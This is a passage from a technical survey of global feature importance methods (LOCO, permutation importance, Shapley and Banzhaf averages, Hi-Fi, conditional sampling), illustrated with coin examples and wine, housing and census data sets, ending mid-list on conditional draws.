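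In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use "suppressor" for a feature that has no association with the target but is related to a feature that has one. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. In the paper's simplest example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the target Y. X₁ is a measurement of Y contaminated by X₂, and adding X₂ to it recovers Y exactly. If Y and X₂ are standard normal, X₂ scores 0 in isolation and 0.5 when restored last. The interaction surplus is 0, the cross-predictability is 1.5 and the covariance term is −2.

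Attending the review session adds 2 points, whereas X₂ has no effect on Y. Yet both features score 0 in isolation and above 0 when restored last, with no interaction surplus and a negative Dep. No calculation with v or DIP can distinguish the two cases, because the same data would arise if X₁ and X₂ were negatively correlated causes and Y were their sum. Martin and Haufe argue that telling them apart requires knowing how the data were generated.

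Researchers disagree about whether suppressors deserve credit. Haufe and colleagues object to nonzero importance scores for features unrelated to the target, because readers take such scores as evidence of an association. A doctor might reject a sound model that ranks age highly, or an auditor might conclude that a model bases its decisions on a protected attribute when it only removes variation due to that attribute from other features. Isolated scores prevent this mistake, since v is 0 for any feature independent of the target. But Martin and Haufe concede that isolated scores are not enough, because these scores also miss features that matter only through interactions. The last score is the relevant one for deciding whether to record patients' ages, and an isolated score of 0 would be misleading.

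Suppression can also come with an interaction surplus. Martin and Haufe describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The measured blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake has a standard deviation of 25 and is independent of diabetes. The variation in glucose unrelated to diabetes has a standard deviation of about 14, and accounting for carbohydrate intake reduces this to 10, which improves the prediction. But the best prediction is a probability, which levels off near 0 and 1, so it can't be written as a function of glucose plus a function of carbohydrates. DIP would therefore attribute some variance to interaction, even though glucose itself is a sum of separate effects.

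### Equal scores without independence

If a feature neither interacts with the rest nor depends on it, its two scores are equal. It is tempting to reason backwards and treat a feature with equal scores as one that acts alone. König and colleagues show why this fails by comparing two targets:

- Y = X₁ + X₂, where the features are independent standard normal variables.
- Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5.

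In both cases, each feature explains half of the variance in isolation and half when restored last. For the sum, this is because the features act separately. For the target with the product, it is because the interaction surplus (26% of the variance) and the dependence (also 26%, from 7% cross-predictability and 19% covariance) cancel. For this target, raising X₁ by one unit changes Y by 1 + √6·X₂, which may be positive or negative depending on X₂.

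With two features, the only sets are the empty set, each feature alone, and both features together. Their values, as shares of variance, are 0, ½, ½ and 1 for both targets. Any score computed from v alone is therefore the same for both targets, however many baseline sets it uses. The additive model g provides the missing information because it is a restricted predictor, not another set of features.

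Even when the correlation between the features is known, the two scores don't determine how much the features interact. König and colleagues give three more targets, all with normal features correlated at 0.5. In each, X₁ explains about 70% of the variance and X₂ about 30%, whether the feature is restored alone or after the other. Yet their formulas imply interaction surpluses of 0%, about 10% and about 27%. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for the exclusive-or of three coins. Common scores for pairs of features either miss the three-way interaction or spread it misleadingly over the pairs.

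### Wine and house prices

König and colleagues decomposed LOCO scores on two real data sets, using explainable boosting machines and ten-fold cross-validation. Explainable boosting machines are additive models built from small trees, and the analyst can choose which interactions to allow. Each data set took about ten minutes on a laptop.

The first data set contains 6,496 wines with ten chemical and physical measurements and a quality rating. By LOCO, density and residual sugar were the most important features and citric acidity was irrelevant. The decomposition showed that citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself but was largely redundant with other features, especially volatile acidity. Residual sugar, by contrast, predicted little by itself, and its high LOCO score was due to the other features.

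Density is one of the features correlated with sugar. Sugar makes wine denser, and the correlation between the two is 0.55. König and colleagues divided the wines into six groups by density and correlated sugar with quality inside each group. They then correlated density with quality while holding sugar roughly constant.

| Feature | Correlation with quality, all wines | Average correlation within groups of the other feature |
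|---|---|---|
| Residual sugar | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Density | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Among wines of similar density, sweeter ones had slightly better ratings. Across all wines this trend disappears, because sweeter wines are also denser and denser wines have lower ratings. This is the same pattern as in the review session example, but in real data. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the variance. It does not seem to depend on the boosting machine. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024) divides the gap differently and uses a simple linear regression on the same wines, and it also found that density and residual sugar each make the other more useful for predicting ratings.

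The second data set covers 20,433 districts in California, and the target is the median house price in 1990. Longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, mostly because of interactions. Either coordinate alone is a weak predictor of a house's price, but together they give its location. Ocean proximity and income were useful on their own but had low LOCO scores, because other features provide much of the same information. Anyone who read the LOCO ranking as a list of separate influences on price would rate longitude above income.

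### Limits of the decomposition

DIP works for squared loss because its derivation depends on adding variances and covariances. With cross-entropy, the cooperative impact becomes a quantity from information theory, and a separate literature on partial information decomposition covers how to divide it.

The decomposition of a LOCO score also treats all the features other than j as one group, so it shows how much j gains or loses from them as a whole, but not which ones are responsible. Within Dep, a redundant partner and a suppressor can offset each other because the term combines redundant and synergistic effects, as Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues point out. König and colleagues looked for partners by decomposing pairs of features. With ten features, this takes 100 fits, because each of the 45 pairs needs a joint model and an additive one, and each feature needs a model of its own.

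Pairs also have a different baseline set from LOCO. Interactions played a larger part when König and colleagues added sugar to one other wine feature than when they added it to all nine. Their explanation is that a model with only two features must use an interaction to capture what other features would otherwise explain. A statement that sugar matters "through dependence" is therefore incomplete without its baseline set, just as the score is.

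Every term also depends on the fitted models. The estimated interaction surplus is the difference between two test errors, so a full model that misses an interaction makes the surplus too small, and an additive model that fits poorly makes it too large. If the full model overfits and has a higher test error than the additive one, the estimate is negative, even though the true surplus cannot be.

When a feature has an exact copy, the division of the total dependence into cross-predictability and the covariance term is arbitrary, even with more data. For coin A, the best additive model can use 2A, 2A′, or A + A′, since all three make the same predictions. If it uses 2A, the cross-predictability is 4 and the covariance term is 0. If it uses A + A′, both are 2, so the total is still 4. The uniqueness theorem of König and colleagues excludes this case. For features with discrete values, it requires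 that every value of feature j can occur with every combination of the other features' values, which fails here because A = +1 never occurs with A′ = −1.

Real features can come close to violating this condition. Longitude and latitude almost determine a district's proximity to the ocean, so the additive model could assign much of the effect of proximity to either the coordinates or proximity itself. For such features, it is safer to report the total dependence than its two parts.

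## Averaging or searching over many baselines

With p features, each feature has 2^(p−1) possible baseline sets. Coin A has 16, and temperature in the bicycle data has 2,048. LOCI, LOCO and PFI each use only one of these sets per feature. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a single set can average a feature's marginal contributions over many sets, or search for the sets over which it adds the least and the most.

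### The Shapley value

The usual average comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. Here the features are the players and v gives the proceeds. Suppose an analyst restores the features one at a time in random order. When j's turn comes, the features already restored are its baseline set. The Shapley value of j is its average gain over all possible orders:

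φ_j = Σ [ |B|! (p − 1 − |B|)! / p! ] × [ v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B) ],

where the sum runs over every baseline set B without j, and |B| is the number of features in B. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in B come before j.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v of all features.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every baseline set get the same score.
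- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any baseline set gets 0.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each score is the sum of the scores under the two.

For the coins, these properties give the scores without any averaging. The value function is the sum of three parts: 4 for having A or A′, 1 for having both B and C, and 1 for having D. By symmetry, A and A′ get 2 each, and B and C get 0.5 each. D gets 1, and the five scores add up to 6.

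### Sampling orders

With more features there are too many orders to go through, so analysts draw a sample:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Perturb all features and record the loss.
3. Restore the features one by one in that order. After each step, record the drop in loss as that feature's gain.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's gains.

If the order is C, A, D, coin B, A′, the gains are 0, 4, 1, 1 and 0. In the reverse order, A′, coin B, D, A, C, they are 4, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Averaging each coin's gains over these two orders already gives the exact Shapley values, because each coin has at most one partner, which comes earlier in one order and later in the other. Real data require many more orders, but the gains in each order always add up to v of all features, so their averages do too.

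With 12 features, refitting a model at every step could require up to 4,096 models, one for each subset. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) uses a single fitted model instead. Covert and colleagues draw one row and one order at a time, start from the model's average prediction, and restore the row's features in that order, using values from other rows for the features not yet restored. In tests on a bicycle-rental data set with 12 features (not the one used by Ewald and colleagues), they used 512 fill-in rows, so one order took 12 × 512 = 6,144 predictions. The algorithm can stop once the largest standard error is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Covert and colleagues found that computing the same scores by explaining individual predictions and averaging the results took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

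*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to data that arrive continuously. It draws one order for each new row and gives recent rows more weight. The paper also points out that SAGE's definition fills in missing features according to the restored ones, while its algorithm ignores that dependence. For the model f = 2A + BC + D, the algorithm therefore gives A a score of 4 and A′ a score of 0, instead of 2 each, although the scores of all features still add up to 6.

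### Which sets a score describes well

Covert and colleagues treat importance scores as an attempt to approximate v, the value of a set, by adding up the scores of its features, plus a constant if necessary. They sort methods by the sets for which this approximation works. LOCO and PFI describe sets with at most one feature missing, and scores for features in isolation describe sets with at most one feature present. Shapley values take all sets into account, matching v exactly for the empty and full sets and minimising a weighted squared error over the rest.

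The coins show what each method gets right. The constant is 3 for the scores when restored last and 0 for the others.

| Set | v | Sum of scores in isolation | Sum of scores when last, plus 3 | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A and A′ | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| coin B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| coin B and C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| all except A | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
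| all | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Shapley values are wrong for both A alone and the set without A. The first of the other two methods gets A alone right, and the second gets the set without A right. No additive score can match every value in the v column, because A and A′ are worth 4 each on their own but only 4 together.

To test the idea on real data, Covert and colleagues drew 5,000 random feature sets for each of four data sets and 1,500 for a fifth. They trained a new model on each feature set and correlated the models' performance with the summed scores of their features.

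| Method | Bank marketing | Bicycle rentals | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| PFI | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| In isolation, refitted | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| LOCO | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

SAGE came first or close to first on every data set, but PFI was never more than about 0.003 behind and was slightly ahead on the credit data. Averaging over baselines therefore improved little on PFI here, even though Covert and colleagues drew each set size with equal probability, which favours scores that describe sets of all sizes. LOCO did worst on the two data sets with the most features, 50 genes and 784 pixels. Removing a single pixel hardly changes the performance of a refitted model, so the LOCO scores there are mostly noise.

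In a second test on the digits, models trained on the pixels that SAGE ranked highest were more accurate than models trained on any other method's top pixels. Scoring each pixel in isolation was best for finding pixels that could be discarded.

### An average still chooses its baselines

Averaging replaces the choice of one baseline set with a choice of weights. For the coins, the average gain over all baseline sets of a given size is:

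| Size of the baseline set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or A′ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| coin B or C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shapley weight | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf weight | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The outer columns show each feature's score in isolation and when the feature is restored last. Weighting small baselines more heavily raises A's score and lowers coin B's, and weighting large baselines more heavily does the opposite.

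Shapley's formula divides the weight equally among baseline sizes, then equally among the baselines of each size. With 12 features, the empty baseline has a weight of 1/12, while the 462 baselines of size five share 1/12. The empty baseline therefore counts 462 times as much as any one of them.

The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, gives every set the same weight. With 12 features, sets of five or six features make up 45% of the average, and the empty set makes up 0.05%. Both averages give the same scores for the coins, but their scores differ when a feature has more than one copy.

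Suppose m features are exact copies of each other, and the information they share is worth w to any baseline that lacks it. A copy adds w if no other copy is already in the baseline, and nothing otherwise. In a random order, a copy comes before the others with probability 1/m, so its Shapley value is w/m. For the Banzhaf value, each of the other m − 1 copies is absent with probability 1/2, which gives w/2^(m−1). If A had four copies instead of one, A and its copies would each score 0.8 under Shapley and 0.25 under Banzhaf. D, which is worth a quarter as much, would outrank them with a score of 1. The five Shapley values would still total 4, but the Banzhaf values would total only 1.25.

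Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study how a seller in a market for training data could cheat by duplicating a data set and collecting payment under several names. They assume diminishing returns, meaning a player never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. In their example, a player adds 3, 2 and 1 on average to sets of size 0, 1 and 2, so its Shapley value is 2. If it splits into two identical players, their Shapley values total 7/3. Only the first copy to arrive adds anything, and it tends to arrive earlier than a single player would, so the weights on 3, 2 and 1 change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The Banzhaf total stays at 2 after one duplication and cannot rise with further ones. This protects a data market against cheating, but it is a drawback for a researcher who has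 measured the same quantity five times and wants to know whether that quantity matters.

*WeightedSHAP* (2022), which deals with single predictions, groups gains by the size of the set. It describes the Shapley value as the simple average of these groups and uses a weighted average instead.

### Weighting orders

An analyst can also give more weight to some orders than to others. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of doing this. Hard constraints exclude some orders, for example by requiring that education come before occupation. Soft weights make some of the remaining orders more likely, so that features with larger weights tend to come later.

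If we know A′ is a copy of A, we can require A to come before A′. A then gets 4 and A′ gets 0. Lee and colleagues applied this to groups of training images of handwritten digits. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a provider of original images received 0.096 of the classifier's accuracy, and one that only copied others' images received 0.085. When originals had to come before copies and other derived images, the scores were 0.527 and −0.003.

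They also applied the method to census records of 45,222 people. A neural network used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the value of a set was the average probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The gain from a person's capital gains (profits from selling assets) depended on whether marital status and capital losses came earlier in the order:

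| Already restored | Share of sampled orders | Average gain from capital gains |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status only | 39% | 0.0166 |
| Both | 46% | 0.0181 |
| Neither | 11% | 0.0184 |
| Capital losses only | 4% | 0.0204 |

The feature adds most when capital losses are known and marital status is not, but that case occurs in only 4% of the orders, so the overall average of about 0.0176 is close to the low end of the range.

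Lee and colleagues check for such effects with a "priority sweep", in which they change the weight of one feature and recompute its score. As they moved capital gains from its earliest permitted position, the seventh, to the last, its score first fell and then rose, a dip that comparing only the two ends would miss. At the early end, capital gains usually comes before both marital status and capital losses, and at the late end it usually comes after both. In between, it often comes after marital status but before capital losses, where it adds least.

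Lee and colleagues took some of the constraints from ChatGPT's suggestions and did not claim that they were causal. Adding or removing one constraint usually changed the scores by less than 5% overall, but a few constraints had a much larger effect.

### Searching for the extremes

Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues search for extreme baselines instead of averaging. Their method, Hi-Fi (High-order Interactions for Feature Importance), computes the gain from adding feature j to different subsets of the other features and finds the smallest and the largest. Together with the score in isolation, these define three parts:

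- unique part = smallest gain
- redundant part = score in isolation − smallest gain
- synergistic part = largest gain − score in isolation

The three parts add up to the largest gain. None of them can be negative, because the search includes the empty baseline.

| Feature | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A′ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
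| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| coin B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Trying every subset is impractical when there are many features, so Hi-Fi builds the baseline one feature at a time. To find the largest gain, it first adds whichever other feature raises the gain from j the most, then the next, and so on. It keeps a feature only if adding it changes the gain more than adding shuffled versions of it would. The search for the smallest gain works the same way.

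This shortcut finds C as the partner of coin B in one step, but it would fail if the target were a product of three coins. Adding either of the other two coins alone would not raise the gain from the first, so the search would stop at the empty set and find no synergy. On their real data, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues also tried every subset and got the same results.

Hi-Fi's synergistic part includes both suppression and interaction, which DIP separates. In one artificial example, two features have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with a part of the target, and −0.5 with each other. If that part has variance 1, the standard regression formula shows that the first feature explains 0.25 of the variance alone and adds 0.56 once the second is known. Hi-Fi counts the difference of 0.31 as synergy, although the target contains no product of the two features.

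In the wine data, density had the largest unique part, as well as the synergy with residual sugar described earlier. It was also one of the three most redundant features, along with chlorides and volatile acidity.

The second data set contained 4,752,682 protons and pions from a simulated particle detector, and the task was to tell the two apart using six measurements. Velocity had a large unique part. Momentum was the second-best predictor on its own, but its unique part was small because other measurements, such as the scattering angle, could largely replace it. Momentum also had a synergistic part, because together with velocity it determines a particle's mass, which differs between protons and pions. LOCO also ranked velocity and momentum highest, but it understated the value of the scattering angle and the energy readings, which overlap with those two.

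### Taking the maximum as the score

Hi-Fi's largest gain is also an importance score in its own right. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, propose it for scientists who want to understand a phenomenon such as a disease, as opposed to engineers who want to understand a model. They derive it from three requirements:

- A feature's score must be at least as high as its LOCO score.
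- Removing other features from the data must never raise the score.
- The score must be the smallest one that meets the first two requirements.

If an analyst keeps only a feature and the baseline set to which it adds the most, the feature's LOCO score in the reduced data equals that largest gain. By the first requirement, the feature's score in the reduced data is at least as high as this gain, and by the second, its score in the full data can't be lower. The third requirement rules out any score higher than the gain.

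Adding exact copies of A doesn't change its maximum score of 4, but the scores no longer divide up a total. For the coins, they add up to 11. In the earlier example with the target ZW + noise, the proxy Q scored 0 both in isolation and when restored last, but its maximum is 0.81, from the baseline {W}. Its Shapley value is only 0.81/6 = 0.135, because that baseline has a weight of 1/6.

Catav and colleagues compared four scores on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients. They measured how well each score ranked genes known to be linked to the disease at the top, where 1 is perfect. They then added three copies of each score's top gene and measured how much that score's top three places changed, where 0 means no change.

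| Score | Top 3 genes | Top 10 genes | Change in top 3 after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Shapley | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| In isolation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| LOCO | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The maximum beat the Shapley value, but scoring each gene in isolation did as well as the maximum in both tests and needs only one small model per gene. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes have no significant synergies. The experiment therefore supports the case against LOCO for correlated genes, but it doesn't show that searching over baselines is worth the effort.

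The computation needed to find an exact maximum grows exponentially with the number of features, as *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) notes. Catav and colleagues sampled 32,768 orders and took each gene's largest gain. If v is known exactly, the result can be too low, because the sample may miss the best baseline, but it can't be too high. If v is estimated, the result can also be too high, because the largest of thousands of noisy gains tends to be an overestimate.

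*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects the requirement that a score be at least as high as LOCO. The requirement conflicts with the paper's "blood relation" axiom, under which only features with a causal link to the target, through descent or a common cause, can have importance. This is a version of the disagreement about suppressors. The suppressor X₂ described by Haufe and colleagues has no association with the target, but its LOCO score is 0.5, so its maximum score must be at least 0.5.

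### The dispute over averaging

One objection to averaging is that it can give very different features the same score. If the target of the coin example contained √2·D instead of D, then D would add 2 to every baseline, and its Shapley value would equal that of A. Yet deleting A would lose nothing as long as A′ remained, while deleting D would always lose 2. With a fixed model, gains can also cancel. In the example where the model predicts X₁ − X₂ from two identical features, restoring X₁ gives −2 over one baseline and +2 over the other, so its average is 0, the same as for a feature that the model never uses.

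Catav and colleagues object to the Shapley axioms. The axioms suit dividing costs among those who benefit, but they doubt that a scientist's question has the same form. Their example is a target that is 1 if f₁ is 1 and at least one of f₂ and f₃ is 1, where all three are independent fair coins. If the value of a set of features is its mutual information with the target, the amount that knowing one tells us about the other, the Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. After they add three copies of f₁, f₁ and its copies each score 0.15, and f₂ and f₃ rise to 0.18. A scientist who suspects a certain mechanism and measures many proteins related to it would thereby lower the score of each one.

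In this example, copying also lowers the total for f₁, from 0.65 to about 0.59, whereas it raised the total in the example by Han and colleagues. Both changes occur because copying gives more weight to small baselines. The total falls for f₁ because it adds only 0.55 in isolation but 0.75 when restored last, while the total for a player with diminishing returns rises.

Covert and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that the alternatives ignore most of the value function v. No single score per feature can describe v completely, but Shapley values give the best additive description under their weighting. They concede that these weights are "perhaps not intuitive" and justify them by the properties they give the scores. Muschalik and colleagues add that the efficiency property gives the scores a clear scale, because the scores sum to the model's total improvement over a constant prediction.

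This defence works if the aim is to divide a total, but it doesn't answer Catav and colleagues, who object to dividing it at all. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that explain single predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense. Choosing a method means choosing axioms, and researchers should state which ones they have adopted.

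The Shapley value has an advantage even when the goal isn't to divide a total. Under v, no gain is negative and every baseline has a positive weight, so the average can be 0 only if the feature adds nothing to any baseline. Neither LOCI nor LOCO can establish this, as coin B, A and Q showed. The guarantee holds for the exact value function but not for a fixed model, whose positive and negative gains can cancel. A small sample of orders can also miss the few baselines over which a feature is useful.

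## Filling in the features that are not restored

A baseline set contains the features that have their true values, but a fitted model needs a number for every input. When an analyst restores coin A over the empty baseline, the model also needs values for A′, coin B, C and D, and A's score depends on where those values come from. LOCI and LOCO avoid this problem by fitting new models without the missing inputs, but any method that keeps the model fixed has to supply values for them.

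### Constants, marginal draws and conditional draws

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare three common ways to fill in the missing features:

- Fixed reference values: a missing feature gets the same constant in every row, such as zero or its mean.
- Marginal draws: the missing features get values from other rows, chosen without regard to the restored features.
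- Conditional draws: the missing features get values that occur together with the restored ones.

Suppose the bicycle model is told that the season is winter but is not given the temperature. A fixed value might be the yearly average temperature, a marginal draw might come from a day in July, and a conditional draw comes from another winter day.

Fixed values take little computation, but they can have a meaning of their own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses this problem for integrated gradients, a method that explains one prediction of a neural network by adding up its gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input. In the article's example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Setting blood sugar to zero then indicates mortal danger, when the analyst only meant that the value is unknown. Similarly, if the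 reference is a black image, the method gives no importance to black pixels, even when they make up the object in the picture.

The coins show how much a constant can matter. With the model f = 2A + BC + D and a reference value of 0, coin B scores 0 in isolation, as before. With a reference value of +1, the model initially predicts 4 for every row, and the expected squared error is 22. Restoring coin B changes the prediction to 3 plus coin B and lowers the error to 16. Coin B now scores 6, although it predicts nothing alone, because the starting prediction was much too high and restoring coin B brought it closer to the average.

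### Original or averaged predictions

Marginal and conditional draws offer many possible values for each row, so the analyst must also decide whether to run the original model on a single draw or to average its predictions over many. For squared error, the two losses are related by a simple formula:

loss with one draw = loss of the averaged prediction + variance of the prediction across draws.

The extra variance is why coin D has a PFI of 2 but adds only 1 to v. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proves that with conditional draws and a perfect predictor, the score of a feature restored last is exactly twice its total Sobol index (not divided by the variance). *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) extends this to averages over n conditional draws per row. The score then tends to (1 + 1/n) times the index, so it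 is too high by 100% with one draw, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred. Dividing the score by 1 + 1/n removes the error.

Hooker and Mentch had already derived the factor of two for linear regression in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019). According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the 2021 version, which added Zhou as a third author, wrongly states that conditional importance and LOCO coincide.

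With marginal draws, scores without averaging need not be twice those with averaging if the features depend on each other. For example, a model might perfectly predict the target X₁X₂, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. If X₁ is restored last, it scores 1.5 with averaged predictions and 2.5 without averaging. If the target and model also include the term √1.4 X₃, where X₃ is independent of the other features and has variance 1, X₃ scores 1.4 with averaging and 2.8 without. It therefore ranks below X₁ with averaging and above it without.

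### Two models with the same predictions

The A-only model, 2A + BC + D, and the split model, A + A′ + BC + D, make the same predictions on real data but have different PFI scores. The table also shows their scores with averaged predictions and with conditional draws.

| Filling in | Position | A-only model: A | A-only model: A′ | Split model: A | Split model: A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, averaged | in isolation | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
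| Marginal, averaged | last | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional, averaged | in isolation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conditional, averaged | last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal, one draw (PFI) | last | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the split model with marginal draws, restoring A gives an averaged prediction of A, which is half of its true effect of 2A, and the error falls from 6 to 3. Restoring A′ as well supplies the other half but lowers the error by only 1 more. This is because the error due to a shortfall is proportional to the shortfall's square, so halving the shortfall removes three quarters of that error.

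Conditional draws give both models the same scores. When A is known, the draw must set A′ equal to A, so both models predict 2A. When only A′ is known, the draw fills in A correctly, so the A-only model predicts 2A even though it never uses A′.

The PFI scores are twice the averaged scores in the last position, so they depend on the model in the same way. Averaging the predictions therefore doesn't remove the difference between the two models.

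Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for explanations of single predictions. If two models agree on every input that can occur in the data, they always get equal scores with conditional draws. With fixed values or marginal draws, equal scores are guaranteed only if the models also agree on every input that cannot occur, so these scores can be manipulated. They cite earlier work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from two popular explanation methods, and later work that used conditional draws to expose the hidden features.

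With conditional draws, a small change in the known values can greatly change the distribution of the missing ones if one feature is nearly a combination of the others. Lin and colleagues' bound on the change in a prediction is therefore looser for conditional draws than for the other two methods.

### Associative importance

Direct importance (DI) uses marginal draws, so restoring a feature affects only that feature's own input. Associative importance (AI) uses conditional draws and credits a variable for everything it reveals about the other inputs. König and colleagues define both in their DEDACT paper. Let J be the variables of interest and C the context, meaning the variables already known. Write X̃(S) for a row that has the true values of the variables in S and conditional draws for all others. Then

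AI(J | C) = E[ L( g(X̃(C)), Y ) ] − E[ L( g′(X̃(C ∪ J)), Y ) ],

where g and g′ are again either both the original model or both averaged versions of it. The context C has the same role as the baseline set B in DI. The difference is in what happens to the remaining inputs. When the analyst adds J, every input that depends on J given C gets a new draw that takes J into account.

In the A-only model, A′ has a direct importance of 0 over every baseline, but its associative importance over the empty context is 4. König and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a person's zip code and job experience, where zip code is associated with ethnicity. PFI and other direct measures give ethnicity a score of 0 because it is not an input to the model. Associative importance shows that information about ethnicity still reaches the prediction.

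With squared error, averaged predictions and a model that makes the best possible prediction, AI(J | C) equals v(C ∪ J) − v(C). This is because averaging the best prediction over the unknown features, given the known ones, produces the best prediction from the known ones. The table's rows for conditional draws therefore repeat the scores computed from v in isolation and last. If J is a single feature, C is all the others, and the analyst uses the original model, AI is called conditional feature importance (CFI). It is PFI with a conditional draw in place of the shuffle.

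A nonzero DI shows that the model responds to a feature. A nonzero AI computed with the original model shows that J and the target are dependent given C in the data. With averaged predictions, this conclusion holds only if the model is optimal and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. Consider a bad model that predicts X₁ for an unrelated target Y, where both have mean 0 and variance 1. When no features are known, the averaged prediction is 0 and the error is 1. Once X₁ is known, the prediction is X₁ and the error is 2, so AI is −1 although X₁ carries no information about Y. With the original model, the error is 2 in both cases and AI is 0.

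### Rows that cannot occur

Marginal draws can combine values that never occur together. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record sex makes a model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and the score depends on how it does so.

To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x₁ to x₅ had a weight of 1, and the largest weights were 1.2 for x₉ and 1.5 for x₁₀. When the features were independent, permutation scores for random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them in the order of their weights. They then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. Linear regression kept the correct order, but forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 observations ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅,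 and often above x₉. Neither correlated features nor a flexible model alone causes the error, but the two often occur together.

A smaller simulation shows how the error arises. The target is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The data lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling x₂ scatters the points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no data. In those corners, each tree in a forest predicts the average of some nearby group of observations, and splits on x₂ instead of x₁ may determine which group. The forest's predictions there change with x₂, so x₂ gets a positive score. With neural networks, the score rises because predictions vary greatly from one fit to the next where data are sparse.

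Hooker and Mentch also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high by the forest's permutation score but low when they shuffled the temperature column and then trained a new forest. They warn that selecting features by the permutation score might lead an analyst to keep temperature and drop the year, which could harm later analysis. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of extrapolation, because a new forest can also use other features in place of temperature, just as a refitted coin model uses A′ in place of A.

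The baseline set affects how many unrealistic combinations occur. Suppose the bicycle model has 12 features, which form 66 pairs. A pair is mismatched if its two values come from different rows. The table shows the number of mismatched pairs for two ways of perturbing the features.

| Features with true values | Perturbed features all from one other row | Each perturbed feature from a different row |
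|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66 |
| 1 | 11 | 66 |
| 6 | 36 | 51 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

PFI corresponds to the last row, where only one feature is perturbed. If the analyst shuffles each column separately, small baseline sets are the worst case, because almost every pair is mismatched. If the perturbed features all come from one row of the data, as the definition of DI requires, they still match each other, and medium-sized baseline sets are the worst. Shapley values average over baselines of every size, so with marginal draws they rely on many unrealistic rows. Averaging the predictions does not help, because the average still includes those rows. A mismatch matters only if the two features depend on each other, so these counts show how many pairs could cause extrapolation, not how much it would change the score.

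### Drawing realistic values

Conditional draws avoid such rows if the analyst knows the conditional distribution, which is rarely the case with real data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues study a simple approximation for a feature j that is restored last:

1. Fit a model that predicts j from the other features.
2. Subtract its predictions from the true values of j to get the residuals.
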